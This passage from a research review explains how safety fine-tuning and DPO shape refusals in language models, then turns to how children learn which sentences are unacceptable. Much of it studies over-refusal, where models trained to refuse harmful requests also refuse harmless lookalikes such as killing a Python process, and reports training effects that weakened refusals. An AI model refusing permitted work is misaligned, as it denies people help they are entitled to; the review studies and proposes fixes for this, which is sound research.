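| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% |

Adding a hundred random examples from Aegis cut unsafe responses by nearly two thirds, but adding a hundred from BeaverTails nearly tripled them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Their own method selected only from harmful requests paired with refusals, while the random method drew on the whole dataset, so some of their method's advantage may come from this filter. Two rival methods that also filtered for refusals had unsafe response rates of 27.9% and 31.1% with BeaverTails, about half the rate for random selection but still higher than with no safety data.

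DataRx looks for harmful requests that the model currently gets wrong. For each request, it measures how strongly the model's own response and the dataset's safe response resemble a refusal in the model's internal activations. It then picks the requests with the largest gap between the two.

A simpler experiment supports this idea. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and gave every request the same one-sentence refusal. In all three cases, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely produced a safer model than training on those it already refused. Since the refusals were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. A parent's reformulation has the same advantage over a grammar lesson, because it comes just after the child makes a mistake.

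They also varied the proportion of safety data while training the models on mathematics problems. A small amount of Aegis data made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the kinds of harm in the examples. With random BeaverTails data, safety got worse as the proportion rose. Where safety improved, over-refusal on XSTest generally increased too.

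These results rule out a simple recommendation such as "use 1,000 refusals". A developer would have to measure both kinds of error with several different numbers of refusals, and repeat the measurements for each new model and dataset.

### How preference training penalizes a response

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself saved before training starts.

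For each pair of responses, let P(w) be the probability that the model now gives to the preferred response and P(l) the probability that it gives to the rejected one. P₀(w) and P₀(l) are the frozen copy's probabilities. Training adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity, called the loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l))])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model has to stay to the frozen copy. The part in square brackets measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

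At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the brackets contain zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is strong when the model favors the rejected response over the preferred one more than the copy does, and it weakens as the model shifts toward the preferred response relative to the copy.

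No other response appears in the formula. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she's away?" and the model has only four possible responses. A rater prefers an outright refusal to full instructions for breaking in. The table shows the starting probabilities and three possible results of training, with β set to 1.

| Response | Start | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
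| Flat refusal (preferred) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 8% |
| Full instructions (rejected) | 40% | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| Hints about weak locks | 30% | 27% | 80% | 10% |
| Suggestion to ask her for a key | 10% | 9% | 10% | 80% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three results have the same loss because in each one the refusal went from half as likely as the full instructions to about four times as likely. Result A is roughly what the developer wanted. Result C is arguably better, since the user gets a sensible suggestion. In Result B, the chance of help with a burglary has risen from 70% to 82%, and the preferred refusal has become less likely. The rater's choice showed that full instructions were worse than a refusal but gave no information about the hints or the key.

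If training could adjust the four responses separately, it would lead to Result A, where the refusal becomes more likely, the instructions become less likely, and the other two keep the same odds relative to each other. But a language model produces all its responses with the same parameters, so making one response more or less likely also changes the probabilities of others.

### Where the lost probability goes

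Probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering the probability of a rejected response must raise the total probability of the others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, showed that a penalty can lower the probability of most other responses too and concentrate it on whichever response was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

To compute probabilities, a model gives each option a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the sum of the results for all options. A penalty on one option lowers its score, but it also raises the score of every other option in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of these other options rises the most.

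Suppose the model in the burglary example now gives hints 70% of the time, suggests asking for a key 15% of the time, refuses 10% of the time and gives full instructions 5% of the time. A single large penalty on the full instructions, with a step size of 2, raises hints to 89.5% and lowers the key suggestion to 6.4%, refusals to 3.9% and full instructions to 0.2%. Hints gain almost 20 percentage points, mostly from the two harmless responses, because the full instructions had only 5 points to lose.

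DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. With only four fixed options, that push would exactly cancel the side effect of the penalty. But real responses are sequences of words, and once two responses diverge, the push and the penalty apply in different contexts, so the side effect may not cancel.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on small open models, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. As DPO went on, the responses they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. Text made up of the model's own most likely next words became far more likely, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63. The most likely words do not necessarily make a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this shift may be why models sometimes start repeating themselves after too much DPO.

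The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to the same cause in models that handle images as well as text. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland first trained the model to produce both the preferred and the rejected responses, and only then ran DPO. The rejected responses were no longer unlikely, so the penalty did less damage elsewhere. When the models were compared after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

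A related problem can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often after it is trained to prefer refusals. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had two models write pairs of responses to unsafe requests, then used DPO to teach each model to prefer refusals. On the training requests, Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate for Google's small Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on requests held back for testing.

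The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a separate scoring model had picked the better one. DPO then raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of a very similar one, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. The same pattern appeared with single words, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

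Razin and colleagues explain this with the vectors a model uses to represent words. In the single-word case, the words that gain most are those whose vectors best match the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and the subtraction can remove what they share, leaving a vector that may point towards "Yes".

When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, training raised refusal rates instead. A refusal and an answer tended to score as less similar than two refusals. The Egida pairs also consisted of one refusal and one answer, and the rejected answers came from the model itself, so it probably did not assign them a very low likelihood. This may partly explain why the Egida training worked, although its designers did not test this.

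Penalties may still be useful for requests unlike those in the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards preferred responses from its push away from rejected ones. On familiar kinds of input, the push towards preferred responses accounted for most of DPO's effect. The push away from rejected ones had no clear effect on those inputs, but later in training it changed how the model behaved on unfamiliar ones.

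### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that they are. Cheng reports no new experiments but tries to explain earlier results, including one in which models trained only with penalties for wrong solutions did as well at mathematics as models trained with standard reinforcement learning.

The argument is strongest for flagrant cases. To decide which of two replies to a grieving user is better, a rater must weigh warmth, accuracy, length and what this particular user wants, and each of these affects the others. No finite set of comparisons could cover every combination. Judging whether a reply contains instructions for making a nerve agent is much simpler and doesn't depend on the rater's taste. Each such prohibition rules out some responses, and no later prohibition allows them again. As prohibitions accumulate, the remaining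 responses should become acceptable, because the model already learned to write sensible ones in pretraining.

Cheng connects this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. The "donate" problem and Gold's toy languages follow the same logic, because reliable labels on bad sentences would solve both. Cheng accepts that prohibitions are not enough for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, and would still use preferences for those.

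The dose experiments support part of this. LLaMA became much safer with a few hundred refusals, and the Egida models learned to resist jailbreaks they had not trained on. Models seem to need surprisingly little data to learn to avoid a good deal of harm.

But those experiments also produced over-refusal, which prohibitions on harm cannot correct. A model that answered every request with "I can't help with that" would satisfy the prohibitions on malware, private data and false citations, but it would be useless. Cheng could add a prohibition on needless refusals, but to apply it someone would have to judge who might be asking and why, which is the sort of judgement that Cheng says prohibitions avoid.

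People don't always agree on what breaks a prohibition. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had three raters label each of 1,000 responses to dangerous requests as safe, unsafe or uncertain. All three agreed on 726 responses, and they split two to one between safe and unsafe on another 151. Prohibitions may be clear for nerve agents but much less clear near the refusal boundary, where a model most needs guidance.

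Training on prohibitions changes probabilities throughout the model, so unlike a list of rules, it can do more than narrow the range of responses. Additional Aegis examples sometimes made models less safe, and Razin and colleagues' training reduced the refusals it was meant to encourage. Cheng expects the probability taken from bad responses to move to plausible alternatives, but the squeezing effect shows that the most plausible alternative can also be bad. This may matter less in mathematics, where a capable model's likely alternatives often include the right answer. If a model's most likely alternative to full burglary instructions is a set of hints, penalizing the instructions may do little good.

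How the training presents a prohibition also matters. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained a small Llama model on code with security flaws, either without comment or with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the model for programs that could easily contain such flaws.

| Training data | Responses with flawed code |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
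| Flawed code without comment | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made almost no difference, and every response from the model trained on them reproduced the warning format. All these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been only 30 test prompts, too few to show that the warnings had no effect at all. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to attribute to a small sample. But these results come from a single model with 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the warnings.

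This result doesn't refute Cheng's argument about penalties, because Enkhbayar did not use any. The model learned by predicting the next word, which makes all the text in an example more likely, including the flawed code that follows the warning. DPO would make the same code less likely if it were the rejected response. In the LLaMA experiments, the harmful answer did not appear, and training raised the probability of the refusal. A developer who wants to use a bad answer as negative evidence therefore has to check whether training makes its text more or less likely, because the model may learn to copy the answer even if it carries a label that a human reader would understand.

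## Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

The squeezing effect moves probability between different responses to the same request. Training also carries a response over from one request to others. A model that learns to refuse "How do I kill a person?" becomes more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?", although nobody has marked an answer to the second question as wrong. How much the refusal carries over depends on how similarly the model represents the two requests.

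An error like "Don't giggle me" also seems to depend on similarity, in that case between verbs. The comparison with over-refusal is an interpretation rather than an established result, but researchers can define similarity exactly in language models and measure it.

### How one training step affects other requests

Suppose a model can only refuse a request or answer it. Let p(x) be the probability that it refuses request x, and let f(x) be the log-odds of refusal, log[p(x) / (1 − p(x))]. The model refuses about 5% of the time when f(x) is −3, 50% when it is 0, and about 88% when it is 2.

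The value of f(x) depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each parameter, how fast f(x) would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

Now take a harmful request h, paired with a refusal in the training data.

1. Supervised fine-tuning tries to make the refusal more probable. One step changes the parameters by η × (1 − p(h)) × ∇f(h), so those that matter most for refusing h change the most. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The factor 1 − p(h) makes the step large while the model rarely refuses h, and small once it nearly always does.
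2. The model uses the same parameters to respond to any other request x. To find the effect on x, multiply each parameter's change by its entry in ∇f(x), and add up the results.
3. This gives the formula

change in f(x) ≈ η × (1 − p(h)) × K(x, h), where K(x, h) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(h).

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. K(x, h) is large when the same parameters affect the refusal of both requests in the same direction.

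A toy model with two parameters illustrates this. The model adds the first parameter to the log-odds of refusal if a request contains "kill", and the second if it mentions a person. A training step on "How do I kill a person?" raises both parameters by the same amount, so the log-odds for that request rise by twice that amount. For a question about killing a Python process, they rise by half as much, because only the first parameter applies. For a question about sorting a list, they don't change.

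K is a simple version of the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a 2018 paper by Jacot and colleagues, introduced the term and proved that the kernel stays constant during training if a network is infinitely wide. Real networks have finite width, and the formula above is only accurate for small steps. It suits fine-tuning relatively well, because fine-tuning often leaves a model close to where it started. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning with an explicit penalty for moving away from the pretrained model is equivalent to learning with this kernel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that the similarity term stays fairly stable while training a network to read handwritten digits. Training such a network on a picture of a 4 makes it more likely to read a 9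 as a 4.

The formula also suggests why ordinary helpful examples do so little to prevent over-refusal. Training on an answered request lowers the log-odds of refusal by an amount that scales with p(x), the current chance of a refusal. If the model refuses both an ordinary request and a harmful one 5% of the time, the scaling factor is 0.05 when it is trained to answer the ordinary request and 0.95 when it is trained to refuse the harmful one. This may partly explain why 20,000 helpful answers did not stop Bianchi and colleagues' models from over-refusing.

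### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model starts with refusal log-odds of −3 for every request, then trains for ten steps on harmful requests paired with refusals. Each step raises the log-odds for harmful requests by 0.5, though in real training the increases would shrink as the model improved. Harmful requests have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0.8 to lookalikes. Ordinary requests have a similarity of 0.1 to both harmful requests and lookalikes.

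The log-odds for harmful requests rise by 10 × 0.5 = 5, from −3 to 2. For the lookalike they rise by 5 × 0.8 = 4, to 1, and for the ordinary request by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, to −2.5. The developers then notice the over-refusal and train for four steps of the same size on the lookalike paired with a helpful answer.

| Request | Refusal rate at the start | After ten refusal steps | After four opposite steps on the lookalike |
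|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5% | 88% | 60% |
| Lookalike | 5% | 73% | 27% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 8% | 6% |

The correction works on the lookalike but undoes much of the safety tuning. Influence between two examples is symmetric, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves for models that handle both images and text. Four steps that reduce refusal of the lookalike therefore also lower the log-odds of refusing harmful requests by 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, from 2 to 0.4. Something like this happens in real models. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) links weaker safety to earlier training on answers to harmless requests that the model tended to refuse.

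If the lookalike had a similarity of only 0.3, the same ten refusal steps would raise its refusal rate to 18% instead of 73%. Two opposite steps would then lower that rate to 8%, and the refusal rate for harmful requests would fall only from 88% to 85%.

The two kinds of request can still be separated when they are very similar, but it takes more training steps. Suppose the developers want the model to refuse harmful requests 88% of the time and to bring refusals of the harmless lookalike back to 5%. With a similarity of 0.8, they would need about 28 refusal steps and 22 opposite steps. With a similarity of 0.3, they would need about 11 and 3.

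### Refusal rates that rise together

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in real safety tuning. They repeated Bianchi and colleagues' method on three newer pretrained models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They trained the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o.

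By the end of training, the two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smallest to about three quarters. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones. The two rates rose together during training.

The researchers also tracked the total probability of a list of refusal openings, which can rise well before a model refuses. This probability changed in parallel for "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" and the harmless "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, it reached about 10% during part of training in the smallest model but barely changed in the larger models. The list includes "No,", which can also begin an answer that isn't a refusal, so the percentages may be slightly too high.

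They then estimated the kernel for 25 toxic prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. An exact calculation would need far too much memory, so they used only the first word of each response, the most probable words in that position, and some of the model's parameters. The first word is a reasonable choice because it largely determines whether a response will be a refusal. Similarity between toxic prompts and lookalikes was already high when safety tuning began and hardly changed during it, so the models had apparently acquired it in pretraining.

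These measurements fit the account above but aren't conclusive. The researchers' measure gives the strength of one prompt's influence on another but not its direction, so it can't show by itself that the influence favours refusal. Lookalikes were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. This finding complicates the picture in which lookalikes are close to harmful requests and far from everything else, and Lu and colleagues say the finding's consequences are not yet clear.

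### Separating lookalikes before safety tuning

If similarity causes the spread, reducing that similarity before safety tuning should reduce over-refusal. Lu and colleagues tested this with Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), which first briefly trains the model on 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. The training acts on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, at one middle layer. It pushes the two groups' activations apart and pulls those within each group together, pushing hardest on the prompts that are most difficult to tell apart. Later layers stay fixed.

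This stage takes less than a minute and is followed by about 20 minutes of standard safety tuning. Its labels are an unusual kind of feedback because they show the model only that two groups of requests differ, not how to respond to either.

The table compares DCR with standard safety tuning and with a version of standard tuning that adds the same 250 lookalikes, paired with answers, to its data. PHTest contains 3,269 automatically generated harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of safe responses to 938 toxic prompts.

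| Model and training | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal (hard subset) | PHTest over-refusal | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 34% | 66% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, added lookalikes | 26% | 47% | 17% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DCR | 7% | 29% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 21% | 41% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, added lookalikes | 16% | 41% | 15% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, DCR | 7% | 15% | 10% | 91% |

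The XSTest results are weak evidence because the 250 lookalikes used in training were XSTest's own safe prompts, so a model could do well on them without learning anything general. The other two columns are more convincing. DCR more than halved over-refusal on OR-Bench in both models, while safety fell by one or two percentage points.

Llama 3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. A judge model preferred the modified model's general answers to the standard version's only 46% of the time.

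After the contrastive stage, the measured similarity between toxic prompts and lookalikes fell substantially, while other similarities changed only slightly. This is the study's best evidence that similarity matters, because over-refusal changed when the researchers changed similarity. The study also includes a proof that pushing activations apart must lower the kernel, but one step uses a lower bound where it needs an upper bound, so the argument has to rest on the measurements.

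### A few shared directions

Harmful requests may influence training more than their number suggests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, computed training gradients for 1,200 harmful requests, 1,200 ordinary ones and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The gradients for harmful requests resembled each other and lay mostly along a few directions, so their effects add up over many examples. The gradients for the other two groups were more scattered, so their effects partly cancel.

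Refusals tend to share stock wording, which could produce this pattern regardless of the requests. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that even an arbitrary fixed text produces large gradients. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues paired harmless requests with the same refusals and measured how much of the gradients' total squared length lay along the ten main directions.

| Training examples | Share along ten main directions |
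|---|---|
| Harmful requests with refusals | 78% |
| Harmless requests with the same refusals | 57% |
| Harmless requests with helpful answers | 29% |

So wording accounts for a good part of the concentration, and the harmful requests themselves account for more.

For lookalikes, the combined push from harmful examples was closer to the gradient for refusing than to the gradient for answering. By the reasoning behind the kernel formula, training on harmful examples should therefore make the model more likely to refuse lookalikes. Chen and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees this increase if the training step is small enough, and checked it on 200 new lookalikes in each of three models. The condition held for 70% to 84% of them, but the predicted size of the change was only moderately related to the actual change, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.37. The formula seems to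 capture a real tendency but is not much use for predicting which lookalikes a model will refuse. Chen and colleagues say that over-refusal may also have other causes.

The researchers also looked at where in the model harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes become hard to distinguish. The model processes each request through 32 successive layers. When the researchers plotted activations in two dimensions, the two kinds of request formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. This suggests that the model computes a distinction between them but makes poor use of it.

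A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, so the later overlap does not prove the information is gone. The separation at layer 13 could also partly reflect stylistic differences, because the harmful requests and the lookalikes came from different datasets. Lu and colleagues had less success with XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts often differ by only a few words. When they sorted its prompts into two groups using activations alone, the groups matched the correct labels less than 76% of the time at every layer.

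### Correcting lookalikes without weakening refusals

Chen and colleagues used these findings to design a training method called GOAL. It uses 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers, and 100 lookalikes with answers. GOAL leaves training steps on harmful and ordinary requests unchanged, but it removes the part of each lookalike step that lies along the ten main harmful directions. Like DCR, it also pushes the activations for lookalikes and harmful requests apart, but it does this at the final layer and during safety tuning rather than before it.

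In the worked example, removing the shared part of each step would keep refusal of the harmful requests at 88% while refusal of the lookalike fell. Each step would then have less effect, so lowering refusal of the lookalike to 27% would take about eleven steps instead of four.

Chen and colleagues give a somewhat different reason for removing it. In the example, the gradient for answering a lookalike is the opposite of the gradient for refusing a harmful request. In real models, the two partly point the same way, so a step meant to teach the model to answer may also encourage refusal.

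The next table gives over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset. "Ordinary fine-tuning" uses the same 500 examples as GOAL but no special method.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DCR | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38% | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 41% | 38% | 27% |

GOAL's training data included 50 other prompts from this subset, which probably helped. But GOAL also refused fewer harmless prompts than ordinary fine-tuning on OKTest, which was not used in training (3% to 13%, compared with 6% to 25%). Safety was about the same or slightly better. Human raters who compared responses from the smaller Llama model found GOAL's useful 76% of the time, against 66.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, so the model was not just replacing refusals with empty answers.

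For the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement. DCR also looks weaker here than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on XSTest in two of the three models, and gave fewer safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, in all three. Lu and colleagues designed DCR for pretrained models that had not yet learned to refuse, whereas these were chat models with earlier safety tuning. Harmful and harmless requests may be harder to separate once a model has learned to refuse both.

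Chen and colleagues also tried giving harmful examples half as much weight. In the smaller Llama model, this cut over-refusal on OR-Bench only from 34% to 31%, while safe responses on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. Lowering the weight reduces both wanted and unwanted refusals, so it trades safety for less over-refusal without improving the trade-off between them.

### One internal direction or several

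Gradients describe how training changes a model. Other researchers have studied activations in models that already refuse, to find out whether all refusals have something in common. They average a model's activations over requests it refuses and over requests it answers, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

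In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely governed whether a model refused harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more complicated structure with a large shared part. It compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions, and to attempt tasks beyond a model's abilities. The directions for these refusals were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Those for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

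Yet artificially strengthening any one of the 11 directions had much the same effect. It led Google's Gemma 2 to refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, up from 50% of each. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model emphasize that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. Rates this close to 100% would make other differences between directions hard to see, but the two refusal rates also rose in parallel at weaker settings. The researchers found that all 11 kinds of refusal used a shared core of internal features, along with others specific to one or a few kinds.

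*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a more tightly controlled comparison, using 213 sets of four closely matched requests. Each set had one request for something the model couldn't know, one for something harmful, and a nearly identical version of each that the model should answer. The directions for "I don't know" and "I won't help" had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layers where they agreed most, and the differences between them became clearer in later layers. Topic and wording can't easily explain the result, since the matched versions shared both.

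In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In the model's internal representations, correct refusals of harmful requests shared one direction across different inputs, while over-refusals had a different direction for each task. The average over-refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.41 to the direction for correct refusals. A wrongly refused translation request looked more like other translation requests than like a harmful request.

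These results are compatible with Joad and colleagues'. If a direction has a similarity of 0.41 to the shared one, strengthening it also strengthens the shared one 41% as much. A strong enough push along almost any refusal direction could therefore make a model refuse more requests of every kind. But the parts that differ between tasks may matter when developers try to correct over-refusal. Teaching a model to translate alarming text, for example, might do little to stop it from refusing to summarize that text. Maskey and colleagues studied only one model, so it is too early to say how general this is.

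Research reviewed in *Risk and Refusal* (2026) also suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. A model could then represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which would fit the separation that Chen and colleagues saw at layer 13. In that case, some over-refusals would occur because the model's response depends only weakly on what it has computed about the request, and teaching it more about which requests are harmful would not necessarily help.

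## Entrenchment and preemption in people and language models

Whether more examples help also depends on what the learner thinks they rule out. A child who hears "She made him laugh" learns that it is good English, but also has to work out whether hearing it is a reason to avoid "She laughed him".

Psycholinguists have argued for more than thirty years about how people learn which sentences are unacceptable when they are rarely corrected. Entrenchment and preemption are the two main answers, and they differ in which sentences count as evidence. Studies of people have given conflicting results, partly because the two kinds of evidence usually occur together. Researchers can also test the two answers with language models, by removing chosen sentences from the training data and training a new model on the rest.

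### One verb, two hypotheses

In linguistics, a construction is a sentence pattern together with its meaning. "He laughed" is an intransitive, which has no object. "She made him laugh" is a periphrastic causative, in which a separate verb such as "make" expresses the causing. "She laughed him" would be a transitive causative, like "She rolled the ball". A child may hear "laugh" often but never in a transitive causative.

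Under the entrenchment hypothesis, each use of "laugh" that a learner hears in another construction makes "She laughed him" seem less acceptable. The learner need not reason for this to happen, although Ambridge and colleagues describe it as an inference from absence. In a simple neural network, strengthening the links between "laugh" and the constructions it appears in weakens its links to other constructions.

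On the preemption hypothesis, a sentence counts as evidence against "She laughed him" only if the speaker could have expected "She laughed him" to express the same meaning. "She made him laugh" counts because it is a longer way to describe the same event, whereas "He laughed" leaves out her part in it. Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, add that a single example is weak evidence, since the speaker may have made a slip or had some subtle reason for the choice, but that the evidence grows stronger as speakers keep choosing the same form. They regard a parent's reformulation of a child's error as a special case of preemption, because the adult's version replaces the child's.

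| Sentence the child hears | Entrenching evidence against "She laughed him"? | Preempting evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "He laughed" | Yes | No |
| "He laughed at her" | Yes | No |
| "She made him laugh" | Yes | Yes |
| "She made him giggle" | No | No |

The last row reflects the usual form of both hypotheses, in which children learn about each verb separately.

Let n(v, c) be the number of times a learner has heard verb v in construction c. If the learner has never heard v in construction A, the entrenching evidence against that use is the sum of n(v, c) over all other constructions. The preempting evidence is n(v, B), where B is the construction closest in meaning to A. When the competing form contains the same verb, B is one of the constructions in the sum, so the preempting evidence is a subset of the entrenching evidence.

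In 2008, the linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch proposed a more precise version of entrenchment, which compares how often a verb appears in a construction with its expected frequency there. Boyd and Goldberg give his example of "Dad said Sue something nice". In a corpus of 136,551 verb uses, "say" appeared 3,333 times and the double-object construction ("told Sue something nice") appeared 1,824 times. If "say" behaved like the average verb, it would have appeared in that construction about 44.5 times (1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551). It never did, so a learner could conclude that the verb can't be used that way.

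Boyd and Goldberg object to entrenchment because people readily use common verbs in unfamiliar constructions, as in "The python coughed her back out". This sentence sounds fine even though speakers often hear "cough" without an object. Preemption can explain this, because "The python coughed" has a different meaning and so doesn't compete with the longer sentence. But entrenchment is only the claim that common verbs resist new uses more than rare verbs do on average, so a few well-chosen exceptions can't refute it.

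### Why frequency counts hardly separate them

Researchers usually test the hypotheses by asking people to rate errors with many verbs. They then check whether the ratings fall as the verb becomes more common, either overall or in the competing construction. These two frequencies tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Children accept "vanish" with an object more readily than "disappear". This fits entrenchment, because "disappear" is the more common verb. It also fits preemption, because Boyd and Goldberg found "make something disappear" about ten times as often as "make something vanish" in a large corpus of American English.

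In two earlier studies that Ambridge and colleagues cite, the correlations between the two frequencies were 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, either frequency accounts for 81% of the variation in the other. Only the remaining 19% can help tell the hypotheses apart, so small errors in the counts may determine which one appears correct. The counts are also rough, because nobody has a record of everything a particular person has heard. They come from newspapers, television or recordings of other families.

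An experimenter can avoid both problems by teaching people new words. In a 1999 experiment by Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello, children aged six and seven heard an invented verb in sentences like "The cow is chamming". Those who also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham" were less than half as likely as the others to say that Ernie "chammed the cow".

### Learners who ignore uninformative examples

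Boyd and Goldberg used invented adjectives to test whether people consider why a speaker chose a particular form. English speakers say "the sleepy boy" but avoid "the asleep boy", and they also avoid putting "afraid", "alive" and "afloat" before a noun. Meaning doesn't explain this, because "the scared child" is fine and "the afraid child" is odd. The sound of the first syllable doesn't explain it either, since people say "the astute comment".

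Adults watched one of two labelled animals move across a screen to a star, then said which one had moved. If the label was "asleep", they could say "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". Some of the invented labels, such as "ablim" and "adax", resembled "asleep", while others, such as "chammy", did not. Before the task, participants watched the experimenter describe twelve scenes. Only these demonstrations differed between the three experiments, each of which had about 20 participants.

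In the first experiment, the demonstrations contained no words like "ablim". In the second, participants heard two such words three times each, in sentences like "The pig that was ablim moved to the star". The third also used these two words three times each, but in sentences like "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". Nobody says "the proud of himself hamster", so the experimenter had to put the description after the noun regardless of what kind of word "ablim" was.

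The table shows how often participants put each kind of adjective before the noun.

| Adjective | No demonstration | Informative demonstration | Uninformative demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, like "ablim" | 62% | 24% | 89% |
| Invented, like "chammy" | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Real, like "asleep" | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Real, like "sleepy" | 78% | 90% | 94% |

Six informative sentences were enough to make people treat "ablim" much like "asleep". The effect extended to two similar invented words that had not appeared in the demonstrations. Participants put these new words before the noun 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the two words they had heard, but the difference was not reliable. The uninformative sentences had no such effect. A learner who only counted how often "ablim" came after a noun would have drawn the same conclusion in both experiments, so the results favour preemption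 over a simple form of entrenchment.

However, the participants already knew how "asleep" and "afraid" work, and may only have needed a hint that "ablim" belonged with them. A child first has to learn that group of words. Participants in the third experiment also put every kind of adjective before the noun more often, 78% of the time overall compared with 62% in the first. Boyd and Goldberg suggest that participants disregarded the uninformative sentences and copied the others. The longer phrases may also have drawn attention away from "ablim", which would weaken learning even if participants did not reason about the speaker's choice.

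Still, small children seem capable of this kind of reasoning. Boyd and Goldberg describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult turn on a light with her head. When her hands had been free, most of the infants used their heads too a week later. When she had been using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, most of them used their hands instead. Dogs did something similar after watching another dog use a paw because it had a ball in its mouth.

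### Ratings of real verbs

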